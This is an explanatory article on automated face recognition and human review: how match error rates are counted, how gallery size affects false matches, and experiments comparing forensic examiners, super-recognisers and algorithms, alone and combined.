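# Automated identity decisions with and without human review

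## How a machine decides who someone is, and how its errors are counted

In an automated identity decision, a computer system determines whether a face, fingerprint or other bodily trait belongs to a particular person. These systems open passport gates, unlock phones and banking apps, suggest suspects to detectives, and alert shop staff when someone on a list of banned customers seems to have walked in. Sometimes the system acts alone. In other cases, a person checks its answer before anything happens, which is called human review.

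Human review can add errors to identity decisions as well as remove them. It is usually justified on the grounds that machines make mistakes, which can strand a traveller or put the wrong man in a cell, but *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) describes face recognition algorithms that have matched and surpassed human performance. Much depends on which kind of error a system makes, how often, and whether anyone is in a position to notice it. The field's international vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2021), counts recognition as automated even when a human assists with it, so the word "automated" does not show whether a person took part.

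### From a photograph to a decision

A face recognition program works in three steps: detection, feature extraction and comparison (Congressional Research Service, *Facial Recognition Technology*). Detection finds the face in the picture. Feature extraction converts the face into a template, a list of numbers also called an "embedding" or "feature vector". Comparison takes two templates and produces one number, the similarity score. According to the US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), the comparison code is usually quite simple, and the hard part is producing a good template.

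Noyes and Hill, in *Automatic recognition systems and human computer interaction in face matching*, explain how programs turn a photograph of a face into a template, which is a list of numbers. Early programs looked for features that engineers had specified. Current ones use a deep convolutional neural network, a stack of processing layers that learns its own features from millions of labelled photographs, with several of each person in different light and from different angles. The first layers respond to lines and dots, later layers combine these into corners, curves and larger patterns, and the last layers produce the template. No engineer decides what each number stands for, so a person can't look through the list and find the one for a feature such as wide-set eyes.

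A common way to compare two templates is to measure the angle between them. Suppose each template has only two numbers, instead of the hundreds in a real one. The templates (3, 4) and (4, 3) point in nearly the same direction, and the cosine of the angle between them is 24/25, or 0.96. The templates (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles, so the cosine is 0. The system uses the cosine as a score and declares a match if it is at or above a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, (3, 4) matches (4, 3) but not (4, −3). Fingerprint systems follow much the same steps but use other features, mostly the points where ridges end or fork.

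Verification is a one-to-one check of whether two images show the same person. A passport gate does this when it compares a traveller's live image with the photograph on the passport chip. An identification search compares one image with a set of stored images, called a gallery, as when police compare a still from a security camera with their custody photographs. Travellers cannot always tell which is happening. An airline that boards passengers by face alone is running an identification search, although it feels like showing a passport to the passenger.

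### Two ways to be wrong

A false match treats two different people as the same person, and a false non-match treats one person as two. At a passport gate, a false match admits someone using a stolen passport, while a false non-match stops the rightful holder. Many papers call these errors "false positives" and "false negatives", which does no harm. "False acceptance" and "false rejection" can mislead because, as the trade publication Biometric Update points out, their meaning depends on what the person claims. Someone registering for the first time claims *not* to be in the database, so if the system matches her to a stranger's record, the false match causes a rejection.

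The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs public tests of these algorithms, and its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains how to count their errors. A tester compares many pairs of images. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that score at or above the threshold, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that score below it. The different people in a pair should be alike in sex, age and ethnicity, because pairing old women with young men, for example, would make any system look more accurate than it is.

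Same-person pairs usually score high and different-person pairs usually score low, but the two ranges overlap, and a threshold anywhere in the overlap misclassifies some pairs. Raising the threshold reduces false matches and increases false non-matches. Noyes and Hill illustrate this with a deliberately weak system. If its operator tolerates false matches on 10% of different-person pairs, it fails to match 13% of same-person pairs. Lowering the false match rate to 1% raises the false non-match rate to 30%, and lowering it to 0.1% raises the false non-match rate to 53%. Commercial algorithms are now far better. Edakoth and colleagues put their false non-match rate below 1% with a false match rate below one in a million, on images like those that governments use. Some trade-off remains, and it grows when photographs are blurred or badly lit.

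Someone therefore has to choose the threshold. According to NIST, it is commonly set to meet a security target or to limit how many cases go to human reviewers. The same threshold usually applies to everyone, even though error rates at that threshold can differ between groups of people.

### What a large gallery does to a small error rate

Suppose that each comparison of two different people has a false match rate *f*, and that a system searches for someone who is not in its gallery of *N* people. One comparison comes out right with probability 1 − *f*. If the comparisons are independent, all *N* come out right with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*. The chance of at least one false match is what remains:

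P(at least one false match) = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

If *f* is one in a million and the gallery holds a million people, the chance of at least one false match is about 63%, but it falls to about 1% if *f* is one in 100 million. When *N* × *f* is far below 1, the chance is roughly *N* × *f*, so a gallery ten times larger gives about ten times the risk.

| People in the gallery | *f* = 1 in a million | *f* = 1 in 100 million |
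|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 20 million | almost 100% | 18% |

The number of false matches also depends on the number of searches. NIST gives the example of a casino that keeps a gallery of 500 known cheats and sets *f* at one in a million. An innocent visitor then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching somebody on the list, so with 10,000 visitors a day, staff should expect five false matches daily. An operator can reduce false matches by raising the threshold, which is why identification searches need higher thresholds than verification for the same level of security. A higher threshold also produces more false non-matches, so the system misses more of the cheats.

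The formula's weak point is its assumption that comparisons are independent. All *N* comparisons in a search share one image, and if that face resembles many others, the scores rise together. In an extreme, imagined case, one person in a hundred has an *f* of one in 10,000, and everyone else never produces a false match. The average *f* is still one in a million, so for a gallery of a million the formula still gives everybody a 63% chance of at least one false match. The average hides the fact that 99 people out of a hundred would never have a false match, while the other would match about a hundred strangers in every search.

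Galleries also differ from the textbook case in that they contain relatives and sometimes identical twins. They often hold several photographs of one person, and a second picture of the same lookalike adds little to the risk of a false match. NIST's test gallery, for example, has about 728,000 images of about 350,000 people. Not all programs make *N* separate comparisons. Some adjust each score based on the rest of the gallery, and others arrange the templates in a network of near neighbours and search only part of it. With some of these designs, the false match rate of a search hardly rises as the gallery grows. The formula gives an order-of-magnitude estimate, but a search system needs its own test, ideally on the gallery and the kind of photograph it will be used with.

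### Why a "93% match" is not 93% certain

A similarity score has no natural unit. Some developers use a scale from 0 to 1, others use 0 to 100, and NIST gives 300 to 10,000 as another example. The scale can also change between versions of the same product. A displayed score of "93%" is a position on the developer's scale, and two strangers may routinely score 93 with one product but rarely with another.

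Even if the error rates were known exactly, the score would not give the probability that a match is right, because that also depends on who walks past the camera. In the casino example, if two cheats come in during the day and the system spots both, two of the seven alerts staff get are correct, so an alert has a 29% chance of being right. The same software, with the same threshold, could instead control a staff entrance with 500 employees in the gallery, where 10,000 people pass each day and only ten are strangers. It would admit a stranger about once in 200 days, and practically every match would be right, leaving aside employees mistaken for one another.

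In police work, the person sought may not be in the gallery. The UK's National Physical Laboratory explains in its report on one such system, NPL (2025), that a search has two settings: how many top matches to return, and what score an image needs to be among them. Investigators have traditionally fixed the number and applied no threshold. The search then returns a full candidate list, the most similar gallery images in ranked order, even when the person is absent and every candidate is therefore wrong.

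Those wrong faces are the most similar out of what may be millions, so they look very like the person sought. Whoever examines the list must be free to answer "none of these", and should have evidence besides the photographs, such as where a candidate was at the time. With a high threshold, however, a search for someone who isn't in the database usually returns an empty list.

### Telling faces apart and leaning towards an answer

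People who compare faces make the same two errors as machines. A simple percentage of correct answers mixes how well a judge tells people apart with how readily the judge says "same". Suppose three judges each see 100 same-person pairs and 100 different-person pairs.

| Judge | Says "same" on same-person pairs | Says "same" on different-person pairs | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
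| Anna | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Ben | 69 | 7 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Carla | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0 |

Ben is more reluctant than Anna to say "same", so he makes fewer than half as many false matches but 15 more false non-matches. A manager who counted only false matches would wrongly conclude that he is the better judge. Carla is worse at the task, because she recognises as many same-person pairs as Ben but falsely matches 31 pairs of strangers.

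The last two columns come from signal detection theory and use the same formulas as Edakoth and colleagues, d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2. H is the share of same-person pairs that a judge calls "same", and F is the share of different-person pairs that the judge calls "same". The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at 0, 84% at about 1 and 16% at about −1. A positive c means the judge leans towards answering "different".

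A machine's threshold serves as its response bias, and its operator can change it. To compare systems without fixing a threshold, researchers plot the true match rate against the false match rate at every threshold. The area under that curve, or AUC, is 0.5 for chance and 1.0 for perfect separation. It equals the probability that a random same-person pair scores higher than a random different-person pair. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.92, and a d′ of 1 to about 0.76. A serious limitation of AUC here is that it covers every threshold, including many that no border agency would use, so two systems with almost the same AUC can behave very differently when the permitted false match rate is one in a million.

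### Where a person comes in

A phone that unlocks when it recognizes its owner's face does so without human review. A passport gate typically opens by itself on a match and refers apparent mismatches to an officer, according to Noyes and Hill. In police searches, a person examines every candidate list before anyone acts on it.

Reviewers see different errors under each of these arrangements. The officer behind the gate can admit an honest traveller whom the system failed to match, but she never sees an impostor whom it matched, because he has already gone through. Shop staff who check alerts can dismiss a false match but have no way to notice a banned customer whom the system missed. Even an officer who reads every candidate list sees only the faces that ranked high enough to appear on it. Edakoth and colleagues cite earlier work that divides a biometric system into capture, processing, storage,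 comparison and decision, each with its own level of automation. Under this division, the "human in the loop" may be a member of staff who positions the camera and reviews nothing.

It also matters whether the reviewer sees the machine's answer before judging, as happens in sequential review. In independent averaging, which papers often call "fusion", the person and the machine judge separately and their ratings are averaged afterwards. Suppose they rate a pair on a scale from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same), and the person gives +1 and the machine −3. The average is −1, so the joint answer is "different", because the machine's confident rating outweighs the person's weak one. In sequential review, the person would have seen the −3 first and might never have given +1. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer against the evidence in view, can arise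 in this way. Independent averaging keeps the two judgements separate, but it needs a person to judge every pair, which is easier for a forensic laboratory than for an airport.

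## Forensic examiners and algorithms on the same test

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) thoroughly tested independent averaging. Professionals, gifted amateurs, students and four face recognition networks judged the same twenty pairs of photographs. The study examined which of them was most accurate, and whether a person and a machine together were more accurate than either alone.

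### Twenty pairs in three months

The team recruited 184 people in five groups. The 57 forensic examiners compare faces for courts, working slowly and writing reports. The 30 reviewers are also trained but work faster, for example to produce leads for detectives. The 13 super-recognisers had no formal training, but they either had qualified on a standard face recognition test or already did this work for a body such as London's Metropolitan Police. For comparison, the team added 53 fingerprint examiners, who have forensic training but none in faces, and 31 undergraduates, who represented the general public.

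Everyone rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from +3 (the observations strongly support that this is the same person) to −3 (they strongly support that it is not). Examiners and reviewers worked in their own laboratories with their own tools and had three months, as they might for a real case. Super-recognisers and fingerprint examiners also had three months, but the students did the test in a single sitting. Some of the gap between students and everyone else may therefore be due to differences in time and motivation.

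The pairs were chosen to be hard. The photographs came from a collection of 9,307 pictures of 507 people taken at the University of Notre Dame during one academic year. Twelve pairs came from a pool on which both the leading algorithms of 2006 and the best quarter of an earlier group of students had failed. The other eight came from a pool on which the 2006 algorithms had failed completely, giving lower scores to same-person pairs than to different-person pairs. The final set had 12 same-person and 8 different-person pairs. Scores on such a test can be used to rank the people and algorithms tested, but not to estimate how often an examiner errs in ordinary casework. The photographs were also roughly frontal and taken with a good camera, unlike most shop security footage.

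| Group | People | Median AUC | Above the 95th percentile of students | More accurate than the best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 53% | 35% |
| Reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 36% | 13% |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | 46% | 23% |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 17% | – |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | – | – |

The four networks, from oldest to newest, scored 0.68, 0.76, 0.85 and 0.96. The oldest was no better than the median student, and the newest scored slightly higher than the median examiner.

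The test had 12 same-person pairs and 8 different-person pairs, which gives 96 possible comparisons between a pair of each kind. The AUC is the share of those comparisons in which the examiner or algorithm rated the same-person pair higher. The best network got 92 right and the median examiner about 89. A difference of about three comparisons is weak evidence for ranking the network above the examiner. The differences among the three specialist groups were not statistically significant.

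The spread within each group matters more for a defendant, because a court usually hears from one examiner, who may be far from the median. Every specialist group included at least one person who scored below the median student, and every group except the students included someone who made no errors. David White, one of the study's co-authors, counts nine perfect scores among the 87 professionals in UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* (2018). White gives the example of Steve Talley, whom US police arrested over bank robberies in 2014. His estranged ex-wife identified him in the security footage and an FBI facial examiner agreed, but Talley was not the robber. He spent almost two months in maximum security detention.

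Examiners rarely made confident mistakes in the experiment. They gave +3 to about 0.9% of different-person pairs (roughly four of 456 judgements) and −3 to about 1.8% of same-person pairs. All groups of forensic professionals, including fingerprint examiners, used the two ends of the scale less often than students and super-recognisers.

### One examiner and one network

Phillips and colleagues combined a person's ratings with the network's similarity scores by rescaling the scores to the range of the human ratings and averaging the two for each pair. They then calculated an AUC from the averages. No examiner saw the network's scores, so automation bias could not arise.

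The median AUC for one examiner averaged with the best network was 1.0, so at least half of the 57 combinations ranked all 96 comparisons correctly. Two examiners averaged together did reliably worse. Without a machine, reaching a median of 1.0 required averaging four examiners or three super-recognisers. Ten students averaged together reached 0.88, which was below the median for a single examiner.

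How much a network helped an examiner depended on how good the network was. The 2015 network did not help at all. The 2016 network, which alone was only as good as a fingerprint examiner, helped about as much as a second examiner would. When an examiner already had the best network, adding a second 2017 network brought no reliable gain.

Once the median AUC reaches 1.0, a twenty-pair test cannot distinguish very good performance from better performance. The test was also a laboratory exercise. NIST, which led the study, said at the time that forensic laboratories did not combine examiners and algorithms in real casework, and that the team had not tested the method there. A laboratory that adopted the method would also have to choose a threshold for the averaged rating, because AUC does not set one.

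### How far the machines have come

The human results may well still hold, but the machine scores are out of date. Current figures come from NIST's public tests, whose verification track has now covered more than 350 algorithms. In March 2026 an entry from the company Iris ID ranked 112th on photographs taken at border crossings, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. With the threshold set to allow one false match in a million comparisons, this mid-ranked algorithm failed to match 1.08% of same-person pairs. The developer Neurotechnology, citing NIST's table, reports a false non-match rate of 0.22% on police custody photographs, with one false match allowed in 100,000 comparisons.

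Identification searches have improved too. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French developer, announced in August that it was among the top performers in NIST's search test, which uses a gallery of 12 million. It says its errors on visa and border photographs are more than 40% lower than those of its earlier entry. NIST ran the test, but this account of the results is the company's own. All these figures are averages over many people, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists how each algorithm's error rates differ by age, sex and region of birth.

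Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, Iris ID's result corresponds to a d′ of about 7, while the best network of 2018, which scored 0.96, had a d′ of about 2.4 on the twenty pairs. Part of this gap exists because NIST's border photographs are easier. They are ordinary official pictures, while the twenty pairs were selected because earlier algorithms and students got them wrong. These figures aren't enough to determine how much of the gap is due to better software.

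Some images are still difficult for algorithms. In its evaluation of search algorithms, NIST (2019) attributed most of the remaining errors to long-term ageing, facial injury and poor image quality. For at least 5% of images, the right person often came first on the candidate list, but with a score too low to distinguish true matches from false ones, so a person had to decide. That share has probably fallen as accuracy has improved. Forensic examiners mostly see the cases that algorithms cannot settle, so the difficult image pairs from 2018 are still relevant to their work, even though the networks from that year are not.

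### People and networks make different mistakes

Averaging two judges' answers doesn't correct mistakes they share. The gain from averaging in the 2018 experiment therefore suggests that examiners and networks make mistakes on different pairs, though it doesn't show how their methods differ.

Each year the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes sets a proficiency test for people who compare faces professionally. The 2018 edition had 13 same-person and 7 different-person pairs. Sixteen examiners, 37 super-recognisers and ten open-source networks scored about equally well on it, with average AUCs of 0.91, 0.88 and 0.88 respectively. The 106 novices averaged 0.76, and the 19 forensic laboratories, which answered as teams, averaged 0.97.

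Examiners and super-recognisers reached similar scores, but the examiners reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the twenty pairs and the super-recognisers 1.1 hours. On a separate 84-pair test, the Expertise in Facial Comparison Test, super-recognisers were already accurate after seeing a pair for two seconds. Examiners needed 30 seconds before they did better than students, which fits their training in comparing faces feature by feature.

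Their errors also have different consequences. In nearly a third of their errors on the proficiency test, super-recognisers confidently declared that two different people were the same person. Examiners made no such errors. Super-recognisers leaned strongly towards answering "same" (response bias *c* = −1.08), while examiners were close to neutral (−0.10). Examiners answered "inconclusive" on 9% of pairs, and super-recognisers almost never did. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, describe the same contrast on the seven-point scale, where examiners used the full range and super-recognisers' ratings clustered at the confident end. Examiners also agreed with one another more than super-recognisers did. A super-recogniser is therefore a good choice for scanning a crowd, where a quick further check can correct a false match, but a riskier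 one for giving evidence in court.

Networks differ from both groups of people in which faces they rate as similar. This difference can be measured with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings put the pairs in the same order of similarity, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. For same-person pairs in the proficiency test, the rankings from people and networks agreed modestly, with an average correlation of 0.27. For different-person pairs, the average was −0.19, so pairs that looked less alike to people tended to get higher similarity scores from the networks.

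The negative sign is weak evidence because it comes from only seven pairs. It could also result from how a test-setter picks hard pairs. If the test-setter includes some pairs because they look alike to people and others because software confuses them, the two kinds of similarity will seem negatively related within the test even if they are positively related elsewhere.

A much larger study from the University of Notre Dame used less extreme material, comparing commercial and open-source algorithms with the judgements of 4,000 people on 329 standardised photographs. The Lucy Family Institute's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are* reports that people and algorithms generally agreed on which faces were similar. People with more natural skill matched the algorithms' judgements at least 15% more often. The race of the viewer and of the face also affected accuracy, and the algorithms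 often disagreed with one another.

Skilled people can agree with a machine more often than less skilled people do without sharing its mistakes, because both they and the machine are usually right. Suppose a machine is right on 90% of pairs and its errors are unrelated to anyone else's. A person who is also right on 90% agrees with it on 82% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a person who is right on 70% agrees with it on 66%. The benefit of averaging a person's judgments with the machine's depends on whether they are wrong on the same pairs.

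A short calculation shows how much. Assume that two judges' ratings are bell-shaped and equally scattered, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors. Averaging keeps the mean of their two separations but shrinks the scatter, which gives:

d′ of the average = (d′₁ + d′₂) / √(2(1 + *ρ*))

Averaging the scores of two judges who each have a d′ of 2 (an AUC of 0.92) gives a d′ of 2.83 (0.98) if their errors are independent, 2.31 (0.95) if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 2 if the correlation is 1. In the proficiency test, averaging a human expert with a network was nearly always more accurate than averaging two experts or two networks. The networks had similar designs and similar training photographs, so they mostly made the same errors.

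### When the weaker judge does harm

The same formula shows that a poor enough partner drags a good judge down. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, set out to find where help turns into harm. The team, from NIST and the University of Texas at Dallas, reanalysed existing answers and defined the benefit of a pairing as:

benefit = AUC of the averaged ratings − AUC of the better judge

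A positive benefit means the average outperforms the better of the two alone. In an invented example, a machine and two people, Dora and Emil, take a test with six pairs.

| Pair | Truth | Machine | Dora | Machine and Dora | Emil | Machine and Emil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | same | +3 | +2 | +2.5 | +2 | +2.5 |
| 2 | same | +2 | −1 | +0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | same | −1 | +2 | +0.5 | +1 | 0 |
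| 4 | different | 0 | −2 | −1 | +3 | +1.5 |
| 5 | different | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 6 | different | −3 | −2 | −2.5 | −3 | −3 |
| AUC | | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The machine makes one mistake, rating pair 3 below pair 4. Dora makes a different one, rating pair 2 below pair 5. Each is confident about the pairs the other gets wrong, so averaging their ratings puts all the pairs in the right order, and the benefit is +0.11. Emil is sure that the two strangers in pair 4 are the same person. Averaging in his rating lifts that pair above two of the same-person pairs, so the result is worse than the machine's alone, with a benefit of −0.11.

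The real data came from the 84-pair Expertise in Facial Comparison Test, half same-person and half different-person. The 73 participants were 27 examiners, 32 students and 14 interested attendees at a professional meeting. They saw each pair for 30 seconds and rated it on a five-point scale. The algorithm, a network published in 2015, had an AUC of 0.947, higher than most participants' scores.

The benefit of averaging a person's answers with the machine's fell steadily as the gap in AUC between them grew. The best cut-off was a gap of 0.092, so people with an AUC as low as about 0.855 could still improve on the machine's result. Averaging everyone's answers with the machine's gave a mean AUC of 0.962, but 18 of the 73 pairings (24.66%) did worse than the machine alone, and the worst fell to 0.874. Selective averaging, which uses the machine's answer alone when the gap exceeds the cut-off,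 raised the mean only to 0.969. It mainly improved the lowest results, so that none fell below the machine's 0.947.

The pattern also held across all possible pairs of people. It matches earlier research on doctors assessing mammograms and skin lesions, in which pooled diagnoses beat the best doctor only when the doctors were about equally accurate.

### How far to trust the cut-off

The general rule is better supported than the exact cut-off of 0.092. The team chose that cut-off because it gave the highest mean AUC on these 73 people, then reported the mean AUC for the same people. Some of the small advantage over averaging everybody could therefore disappear with new participants.

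A repeat on the twenty pairs of 2018 gave a cut-off of 0.188, twice the earlier value. The machine in this test was the best 2017 network, with an AUC of 0.958, and people with AUCs as low as 0.770 could still help. Averaging the machine with all 184 participants gave a mean AUC of 0.944, below the machine alone, while selective averaging reached 0.975. The rule still worked with a different test and machine, but a laboratory could not have used one test's cut-off on the other.

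The machine's score depends just as much on the test. The same 2015 network scored 0.947 on the 84 pairs but 0.68 on the twenty, level with the median student. Whether a person performs close to a machine therefore depends on which photographs are used.

The strong correlation between accuracy gap and benefit, −0.90 across the 84 human-machine pairs, is less surprising than it sounds. Every pair used the same machine, and most people were less accurate than it was. For them, a larger gap just means a less accurate person, and less accurate people make worse partners. The correlation for pairs of people, −0.74, is better evidence that closeness itself matters, because both accuracies vary in those pairs.

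Applying the rule also requires knowing how accurate each person is. The researchers calculated this from the same answers they were averaging, but a laboratory would need a separate test. An AUC of 0.855 on 84 pairs has a standard error of about 0.04 by the usual approximation, so someone who scored 0.855 one month could easily score 0.81 or 0.90 the next and move in or out of the group whose ratings count.

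These results do not apply directly to an officer who sees the machine's answer first. Phillips and colleagues (2025) cite experiments in which human supervision made a system less accurate because people overrode its correct answers.

### What a stronger machine leaves for people to add

Both machines in the reanalysis are old. A partner can raise a machine's AUC by at most the difference between that AUC and 1, which is 0.053 for a machine at 0.947 and 0.01 for one at 0.99.

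The number of people who can help shrinks too. According to the formula for averaged ratings, a person improves on the machine only if:

d′ of the person > d′ of the machine × (√(2(1 + *ρ*)) − 1)

If human and machine errors are independent, the person needs at least 41% of the machine's d′. The cut-off on the twenty pairs matches this almost exactly. The cut-off on the 84 pairs implies a correlation of about 0.37 between the errors, which raises the minimum to about 65%. The table extends both cases to stronger machines. Its values are projected from a simple model, and nobody has measured them.

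| AUC of the machine | Lowest AUC that helps, independent errors | Lowest AUC that helps, correlation of 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.947 | 0.75 | 0.855 |
| 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

If a machine scored 0.99 on those twenty pairs and its errors were independent of people's, the median examiner and the median reviewer from 2018 would still improve its score, but the median student would not. At 0.999, only the examiner would. With the higher correlation between errors, even the median examiner would fall just short of improving a score of 0.99.

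Part of the harm comes from giving both judges equal weight. Suppose a machine with an AUC of 0.99 works with a median student at 0.68, and their errors are independent. Averaging their ratings equally gives an AUC of 0.976. Giving the machine's rating about five times the weight of the student's raises it to 0.991, but a gain of 0.001 over the machine alone would hardly justify having a person judge every pair.

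The case for averaging an examiner's rating with an algorithm's is therefore strongest for old, damaged or badly lit pictures, where algorithms are weakest, and for examiners whose accuracy a laboratory has measured on such pictures. On ordinary border-crossing photographs, a middling 2026 algorithm misses about one same-person pair in a hundred when set to allow one false match per million different-person pairs. Probably few people come close enough to that accuracy for their ratings to improve the average.

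## Experiments in which people see the machine's answer first

Officers who handle a passport gate's referrals and guards who check a shop's alerts see the machine's answer before they decide, rather than judging independently and having their answers averaged with the machine's. They would improve on the machine if they kept its right answers and corrected its wrong ones. In most face-matching experiments with an accurate machine, however, the average reviewer's final decisions were less accurate than the machine's own.

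### Five experiments with simulated assistants

Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, ran five experiments with UK residents who signed up online, and registered their predictions and analyses in advance. In the baseline phase, participants judged 84 pairs of photographs without the computer's help. Half of the pairs showed the same person. In the assisted phase they judged another 84 pairs, with "Computer says:" and either "same" or "different" shown under the question. The faces stayed on screen until they answered. They were told to make their own decision and to correct the computer when they thought it was wrong. A control group saw "offline" in place of the computer's answer.

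The pairs came from the Expertise in Facial Comparison Test, which also supplied the data for the 2025 study of when a weaker partner does harm. A real network from the University of Surrey classified all 168 pairs correctly, so the researchers reversed some of its answers to create errors for participants to catch. In four of the experiments, they reversed the answers for the pairs whose similarity scores were closest to the network's threshold, where a real system is most likely to fail. The resulting answers were correct for 97.6%, 92.9%, 90.5% or 54.8% of pairs. Participants knew the exact figure in every experiment except 2b.

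| Experiment and assistant | People unaided | People aided | Assistant alone | d′ (unaided / aided / assistant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: answer only | 75.5% | 83.5% | 97.6% | 1.67 / 2.34 / 3.96 |
| 1b: answer and similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% | 97.6% | 1.63 / 2.52 / 3.96 |
| 2a: accuracy known | 76.6% | 84.0% | 92.9% | 1.70 / 2.28 / 2.93 |
| 2b: accuracy unknown | 74.3% | 81.2% | 92.9% | 1.55 / 2.08 / 2.93 |
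| 2a: weak assistant, accuracy known | 73.9% | 73.6% | 54.8% | 1.51 / 1.43 / 0.24 |
| 2b: weak assistant, accuracy unknown | 76.0% | 75.0% | 54.8% | 1.57 / 1.48 / 0.24 |
| 3: wrong on pairs that people find easy | 75.3% | 82.9% | 90.5% | 1.58 / 2.27 / 2.62 |
| 3: wrong on pairs that people find hard | 76.5% | 83.1% | 90.5% | 1.67 / 2.13 / 2.62 |

People's accuracy rose by between 6.6 and 10.4 percentage points when they had an accurate assistant. Practice can't explain this, because the control groups' accuracy changed by no more than 1.2 points. But every group with an accurate assistant was still between 7 and 14 points less accurate than the assistant alone. A manager who only compared staff with and without the software would see the improvement but miss this shortfall.

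The weak assistant was only slightly more accurate than chance, yet it did not measurably reduce people's accuracy, even when they knew only that it would be right on "most" pairs. They evidently did not follow it blindly. Carragher and Hancock suggest that people judge a system's quality by the mistakes they notice.

The participants were untrained people paid £2.50 for about 18 minutes' work, and some may not have tried as hard as an officer would. The researchers respond to this concern with earlier results for passport-issuing officers, who were no more accurate on average than untrained people and ranged individually from 57% to 95%. Their reply is fairly convincing for ordinary checking staff, but not for forensic examiners. Carragher and Hancock asked for tests on border officers and others who use these systems daily, but the follow-up experiments of 2024 and 2025 again used members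 of the public.

### Overruling right answers and accepting wrong ones

Reviewers who see the machine's answer first can accept its wrong answers, sometimes through automation bias, or overrule its right ones, which psychologists call disuse. Only disuse can make their accuracy lower than the machine's own, because accepting a wrong answer adds no new error.

In 100 decisions at the rates of experiment 1a, the assistant gets 97.6 right and 2.4 wrong, and 83.5 are right after review. Reviewers must therefore have overruled between 14.1 right answers (97.6 − 83.5), if they corrected none of the assistant's errors, and 16.5, if they corrected all of them. The exact number can't be worked out from the published averages, but review removed at most 2.4 errors and added at least 14.1.

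In a later experiment, *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) tested 160 Americans on a different and easier set of photographs, with 40 pairs in each phase and an assistant that was right on 95%. Accuracy rose from 82.2% without the assistant to 91.3% with it. The researchers also reported people's accuracy on the pairs that the assistant got wrong, which is enough to work out what happened in an average 100 decisions.

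| | Assistant right (95) | Assistant wrong (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts its answer | 88.5 | 2.2 |
| Reviewer overrules it | 6.5 | 2.8 |

Reviewers accepted 44% of the machine's wrong answers and overruled only 7% of its right ones. But because there were nineteen times as many right answers as wrong ones, review added a net 3.7 errors per hundred decisions. The imbalance grows as machines improve. If reviewers behaved the same way with a system that erred once in 1,000 decisions, they would overrule about 68 right answers and correct the one wrong answer about half the time. They might, however, learn to overrule such a system less.

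This count weights all errors equally, which a border agency would not do. Sending an honest traveller for a second look delays them by a few minutes, and an agency may willingly accept many such delays to stop one impostor. But reviewers sometimes also overrule a correct "different", which lets an impostor through.

A reviewer of average ability can add little to a system that is right on 97.6% of pairs, and would do best to accept nearly all of its answers. Such a system is right 41 times for each time it is wrong, so an ideal reviewer would overrule it only when her own impression of the faces favoured the other answer by more than 41 to 1. If she had the participants' average unaided sensitivity, a d′ of 1.67, and her errors were unrelated to the machine's, then under the usual bell-curve assumptions she would reverse about three decisions in a thousand, two of them rightly and one wrongly.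 The participants in experiment 1a reversed at least 140 in a thousand. Review could add more if the reviewers were much better at comparing faces, or if the machine's errors were on pairs that people find easy.

### Errors that people find easy

Carragher and Hancock's third experiment tested that last possibility. Real systems sometimes fail on faces that no person would confuse. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) includes reports of passport gates accepting men as women. In the experiment, each assistant made eight errors in 84 pairs. One made its errors on pairs that 89% to 99% of earlier participants had judged correctly without help, and the other on the hardest pairs, which 22% to 70% had judged correctly.

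The assistant that failed on easy pairs made eight errors, and anyone who corrected them and accepted its other answers would have scored 100%. The researchers predicted that people using this assistant would outperform it, but they averaged 82.9% against its 90.5%. They also improved no more than the group whose assistant failed on hard pairs. When the assistant gave a wrong answer on an easy pair, fewer people got that pair right than had done so alone. The drop was larger for hard pairs, probably because people rely more on the machine when they are unsure.

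Even if this group had fixed every blunder the machine made, its final score means that it would have overruled 17 right answers per hundred decisions. The machine's silly mistakes may have made it look unreliable, so that people stopped believing it on the difficult pairs too, where it was right and they were wrong. The experiment did not test this explanation. It was also the least decisive of the comparisons with an accurate assistant, with 38 people in the group and a fairly small gap in sensitivity (2.27 against 2.62).

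### How a label changes a judgement

Two earlier experiments isolated the influence of the machine's answer by making it much less reliable. Fysh and Bindemann showed 30 students 210 pairs of faces, each with a coloured label reading "same", "different" or "unresolved". The labels were right on 60% of pairs, wrong on 20% and unresolved on the rest. The students knew that some labels were wrong and had been told to ignore every label. Even so, their accuracy on same-person pairs was 81% when the label was right, 76% when it was "unresolved" and 72% when it was wrong. For different-person pairs, the figures were 69%, 63% and 61%. Only the difference between right and wrong labels was statistically significant.

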